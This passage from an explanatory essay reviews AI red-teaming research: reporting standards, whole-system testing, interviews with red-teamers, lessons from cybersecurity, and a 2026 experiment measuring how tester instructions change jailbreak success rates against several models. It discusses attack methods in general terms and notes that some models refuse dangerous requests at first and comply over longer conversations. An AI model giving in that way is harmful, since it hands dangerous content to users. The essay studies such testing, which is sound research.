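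A sensible compromise would be to standardise the reporting and leave the search open. Feffer and colleagues' minimum for a report covers the resources used, whether the exercise met its stated goals, what the developers fixed as a result, and what other tests they ran, but it doesn't prescribe where a red team should look. The compromise would also fit *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2024), in which Bullwinkel and colleagues warned against confusing red-teaming with safety benchmarking and stressed the role of human judgment.

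In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in individual models and overlooks what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact. Better reporting wouldn't solve this problem. They propose red-teaming both the model and the whole system throughout its development, with teams that combine technical and social expertise. The Air Canada case supports their argument, because the harm depended on the airline's refund policy as well as on the model.

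This is a fair criticism of the 2024 paper, which deals mainly with models, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI and Mozilla had both urged NIST to consider whole systems too. Heidari's list of questions at the Carnegie Mellon meeting included whether the test covers "the AI model in isolation or the broader system", but the published question bank has no question directly about this. One would be easy to add, but testing a whole system is much harder, since the same model may end up in thousands of products that its developer knows little about.

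### Red-teaming since 2024

More recent evidence suggests that researchers still mean different things by red-teaming. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and typically measured success by how many attacks worked and how varied they were. The other two treated it as a classification task, checking output against fixed definitions of harm.

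Many of the gaps Feffer and colleagues had identified remained. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, although some models refuse a dangerous request at first and give in over a longer conversation. Those who reused an existing collection usually adopted its definition of harm. They also disagreed on what counts as a success. If a model responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with steps that would never work, some would record a harmful output and others wouldn't. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, and they seldom asked which groups a risk would affect.

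These interviews provide little evidence about what happens inside companies, because fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three of the 16 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited from industry agreed to take part. Outsiders can also find it hard to run safety tests themselves. One participant's lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its tests had broken the terms of use.

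Industry shows some signs of change. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes companies increasingly spreading red-teaming across teams that include policy analysts, product managers and experts in other fields, which is close to what Feffer and colleagues had recommended. But red-teaming still competes with product releases for time, and a hurried team has the same reason as the crowdworkers of 2022 to look for whatever is easiest to find. Feffer has since studied how testers' instructions affect what they find.

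## Later work on red-teaming: cybersecurity practice and the effect of instructions

For decades, companies have hired people to break into their computer networks, usually under a written agreement that sets out what the testers may attack and how they will report their findings. AI red-teaming took its name from this practice but adopted little of its procedure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argued that AI red-teamers should adopt the procedure too, and treat their work as a specialised form of cybersecurity red-teaming. Anusha Sinha and Keltin Grimes of the Software Engineering Institute, where Feffer had interned, led the work, and Feffer was one of the five other authors.

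Their main reason is that an AI product consists largely of ordinary software. A company's chatbot may have a login page and draw on a customer database, and an attacker who wants the customer records will use whichever part is weakest. Testers who examine only the AI model or only the ordinary software could miss a flaw in the other, such as a hole in the login page or a way to get the records out of the chatbot.

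To show how much the two fields differ, Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming, using an earlier review by largely the same group. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. The AI papers also left out several standard stages of a security test, including planning it with the host organisation, scanning the host's systems and attacking the ordinary software.

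The 99-to-0 split is weaker evidence than the missing stages, because attacking an AI system is more or less what makes a paper count as AI red-teaming. But the missing stages only show what researchers publish. An academic testing a new method on a downloaded model has no host organization to plan with. The two kinds of work may be closer inside companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on tests of 100 products at Microsoft, wrote that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones.

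### What each field could learn

AI red-teamers would gain a stricter habit of threat modelling from cybersecurity. Security testers describe particular attackers, with their goals, resources and usual methods, and spend their limited time on the attacks those people are likely to try. Sinha and colleagues complain that researchers who study ways around a model's safeguards often don't specify the attacker or check whether the same information could be found with a web search.

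They would also gain rules of engagement, a written agreement that sets a test's scope and limits, protects the testers legally, and sets when they may publish. The usage policies of leading AI companies often give good-faith researchers no such legal protection. Security researchers also have an established process for telling every affected company about a flaw before they publish it. Sinha and colleagues describe what can happen without good coordination. Researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that exposed training data, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Finally, security testers share large, well-maintained collections of free tools, whereas many AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody maintains.

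Security teams would learn about failures they rarely see. They have mostly focused on harm to the organisation that hired them, but a chatbot can also harm its users or the public. AI failures are harder to predict and explain than a typical software bug, and many have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise building products that stay safe when the model misbehaves. Security teams have some experience of this from Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix. The industry blocks the Spectre attacks it knows about and tries to make new ones harder.

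Some people in the field think that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions, such as separate centres for reporting flaws and reward schemes for finding them. They worry that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Practitioners have made similar points. Gavin Klondike, a panelist in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, calls AI red-teaming "more holistic than traditional red teaming" because it also covers safety and ethics. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* calls traditional red-teaming "not adequate for AI".

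Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers take the easiest route, whatever kind of component it runs through. They add that somebody has to test the whole system, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system and good controls can keep a system safe despite unsafe components.

This is convincing for attacks, but a lot of the harm from AI involves no attacker. The Air Canada customer who got the wrong refund advice had asked an ordinary question. Sinha and colleagues partly accept the point, since they recommend consulting psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when a test covers harms outside normal security work. A security team that did this would be doing something close to the broader practice their opponents want. The remaining dispute is mostly about institutions, and here Sinha and colleagues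 have the better case, because extending reporting centres that already work is cheaper than building new ones. Majumdar and colleagues also drew on cybersecurity experience when they argued for testing whole systems.

Rules of engagement specify which risks testers should prioritize and which methods they may use. As a side effect, they influence what the testers find, which matters for Feffer's next study.

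Feffer had been varying such instructions in the classroom. With Manish Nagireddy of IBM Research and Ioana Baldini of Bloomberg, Feffer ran tutorials at two AI conferences in 2025, AAAI and NAACL. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) describes the plan for the NAACL tutorial, a three-hour session for 30 to 50 people. After an introduction, participants would test public chatbots in pairs, first without restrictions and then with a specific risk to look for, and discuss each round afterwards.

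The last half hour covered problems that red-teaming can't address. One was algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. If every employer in a city screens applicants with one model, they may all reject the same person, and a red team that reads the model's answers one at a time would see nothing wrong.

### How much instructions vary

In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues published a study designed to measure the effect of changing the instructions, which the tutorials were not meant to do. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 using human testers and 190 automated, and identified thirteen dimensions along which the instructions differed.

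The instructions varied widely in length, from a single line to more than 500 words. Some did not define what counted as harmful, while others defined each category of harm in detail. Human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and their pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts. The other dimensions include the testers' expertise, what they may do, and how they report their findings. The instructions for two tests of the same system for the same harm may therefore have almost nothing in common.

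Feffer and colleagues could review only public material, and some organisations mention a red-teaming exercise without describing the instructions. Three of the researchers sorted overlapping parts of the material and settled disagreements by discussion, so there is no figure for how often they agreed. Neither problem much weakens the finding that instructions vary widely, since a few clear examples at each extreme are enough to establish it.

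### The experiment

Feffer and colleagues compared the influence of instructions to the framing effect in psychology. In the classic example, people choose differently between two health programmes depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, although the outcomes are the same. Language models are known to be sensitive to wording, so the researchers called some effect of instructions "close to a foregone conclusion". They wanted to know how large it was and which features of the instructions produced it.

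They used five real sets of instructions for human testers as templates, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each template for three domains of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 instruction sets.

Another copy of the same AI model then acted as the tester. It wrote 100 test prompts for each instruction set, and an automated procedure refined them against five target models, three from the French company Mistral and two from the Chinese company Z.ai. This produced 22,500 attempts, but some models failed to respond properly, which left 20,812 usable attempts. A Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as harmful. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts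 that reached this threshold, was about 17% overall.

All five targets were models that anyone can download and whose licences allow this kind of testing. Feffer and colleagues had asked several companies for permission to test their closed models and received no reply. They did have authorised access to one company's leading model, which they don't name, and repeated parts of the experiment with it.

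The statistical analysis related success to the instructions' level of detail and length, and to whether they contained examples or defined the harm. All four made a detectable difference. The average success rate ranged from 16% to 18% across levels of detail and from 15% to 19% across lengths. It differed by about four percentage points between instructions with and without definitions, and by about seven between those with and without examples.

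Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much success varied between harm domains, templates and target models after allowing for those four properties. They expressed this variation as a change in the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table converts a typical change, one standard deviation, into success rates, starting from 17%.

| What changes | Typical change in the odds | Success rate if it rises | Success rate if it falls |
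| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template | 1.16 times | 19% | 15% |
| Harm domain | 1.24 times | 20% | 14% |
| Target model, among the five | 1.31 times | 21% | 14% |
| Target model, with the unnamed company's model added | 5.7 times | 54% | 3% |

### Can anyone read the results without the instructions?

Feffer and colleagues concluded that the choice of harm domain is "nearly as consequential" as the choice of model, and that a success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable". The table supports the first claim only for the five downloadable models, which were about equally easy to attack. When the company's much better defended model is included, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of domain. Someone choosing between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one would probably see the difference under most reasonable instructions.

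It is also odd to treat the harm domain as framing. In the health example the two descriptions have the same meaning, but looking for physical harm and looking for psychological harm require different tests, so a difference in results need not come from wording. The three levels of detail have a similar problem, because they differ in subject as well as precision. For autonomy, the broad version concerned people's control over their own decisions and work, the middle version concerned copyright, and the most detailed version added a request for a long passage from a particular novel.

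Averages hide some large differences, which are better evidence for the researchers' view. With the oldest Mistral model, the success rate for autonomy harm ranged from 10% to 24%, depending on the level of detail. For physical harm with the larger Z.ai model, it ranged from 5% to 14%. A developer who reported only the lower figure could make the same model look two or three times as safe, and readers who knew only the broad domain could not tell.

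Feffer and colleagues also compared the variance of their statistical predictions, which was 0.243 when they included harm domain and template and 0.293 when they included the target model instead. They took this to show that instructions matter nearly as much as the model. But the four properties of the instructions account for 0.228 of each figure, so domain and template add only 0.015, while the target model adds 0.065. If instructions matter as much as Feffer and colleagues believe, it is mainly because of those four properties, and the researchers deliberately varied only one of them, the level of detail.

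Whether the instructions included examples or definitions depended only on the template. Two of the five templates contained examples and three didn't, and definitions were split the same way. The templates also differed in many other respects. The Gray Swan instructions were for professionals testing computer systems, while Meta's asked people to chat with a bot. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that, with five templates, it is very hard to separate the effect of an example from that of the surrounding text.

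When the researchers repeated the experiment with the unnamed company's model writing the instructions and the attacks, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant in the original analysis. They became significant only after the researchers removed the term that accounted for other differences between templates. Without that term, the analysis treats thousands of attempts based on five templates as separate evidence about examples, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no significant effect when the company's model was the only target.

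The same repeat experiment also offers some support for the general claim. With the stronger attacker, the unexplained variance between templates was about ten times as large as before, so a typical change of template would change the odds by a factor of about 1.6. The choice of template may therefore matter more when the tester is more capable, though nobody yet knows which features of the text are responsible.

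The full analysis explains only about 10% of the variance in the main results, and the four properties account for about six of those ten points. The figure refers to single attempts, and knowing that a certain combination succeeds 17% of the time doesn't show which attempts will succeed. Instructions can therefore have a real effect on the average even when the figure is low, but the effects in this experiment were mostly modest.

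The main results also depend on a single AI judge, Gemini. Using the same judge throughout keeps the comparisons consistent, but Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that another might have produced "completely different" rates. If Gemini is stricter about some harms than others, that explains part of the difference between domains. The researchers also read some of the attacks and found that their content changed with the instructions, so the judge is unlikely to explain all of the differences.

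No human testers took part, although all five templates came from exercises with people. A person can ask the organisers what they meant, ignore some of the instructions or lose interest, and any of these could make the wording matter more or less than it did for an AI tester. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with people, and they hope their study will encourage such research.

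Calling such a result "uninterpretable" is therefore too strong. A reader who learns that a test for physical harm succeeded 17% of the time knows something useful about the model, even without the exact instructions. But the reader can't reliably conclude that this model is safer than one with a 20% rate on somebody else's test, because a change of instructions could easily produce a gap of that size.

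Feffer and colleagues advise organisers to publish their instructions, or to describe them along the thirteen dimensions if the full text could help someone misuse a model. This advice seems sound on this evidence. The 2024 question bank already included a question about the instructions testers had received, and the dimensions make it clearer what a good answer would contain. Publishing the instructions also lets other researchers check how much the wording mattered. Feffer and colleagues could do this with these five templates because the organisations behind them had made the text public.
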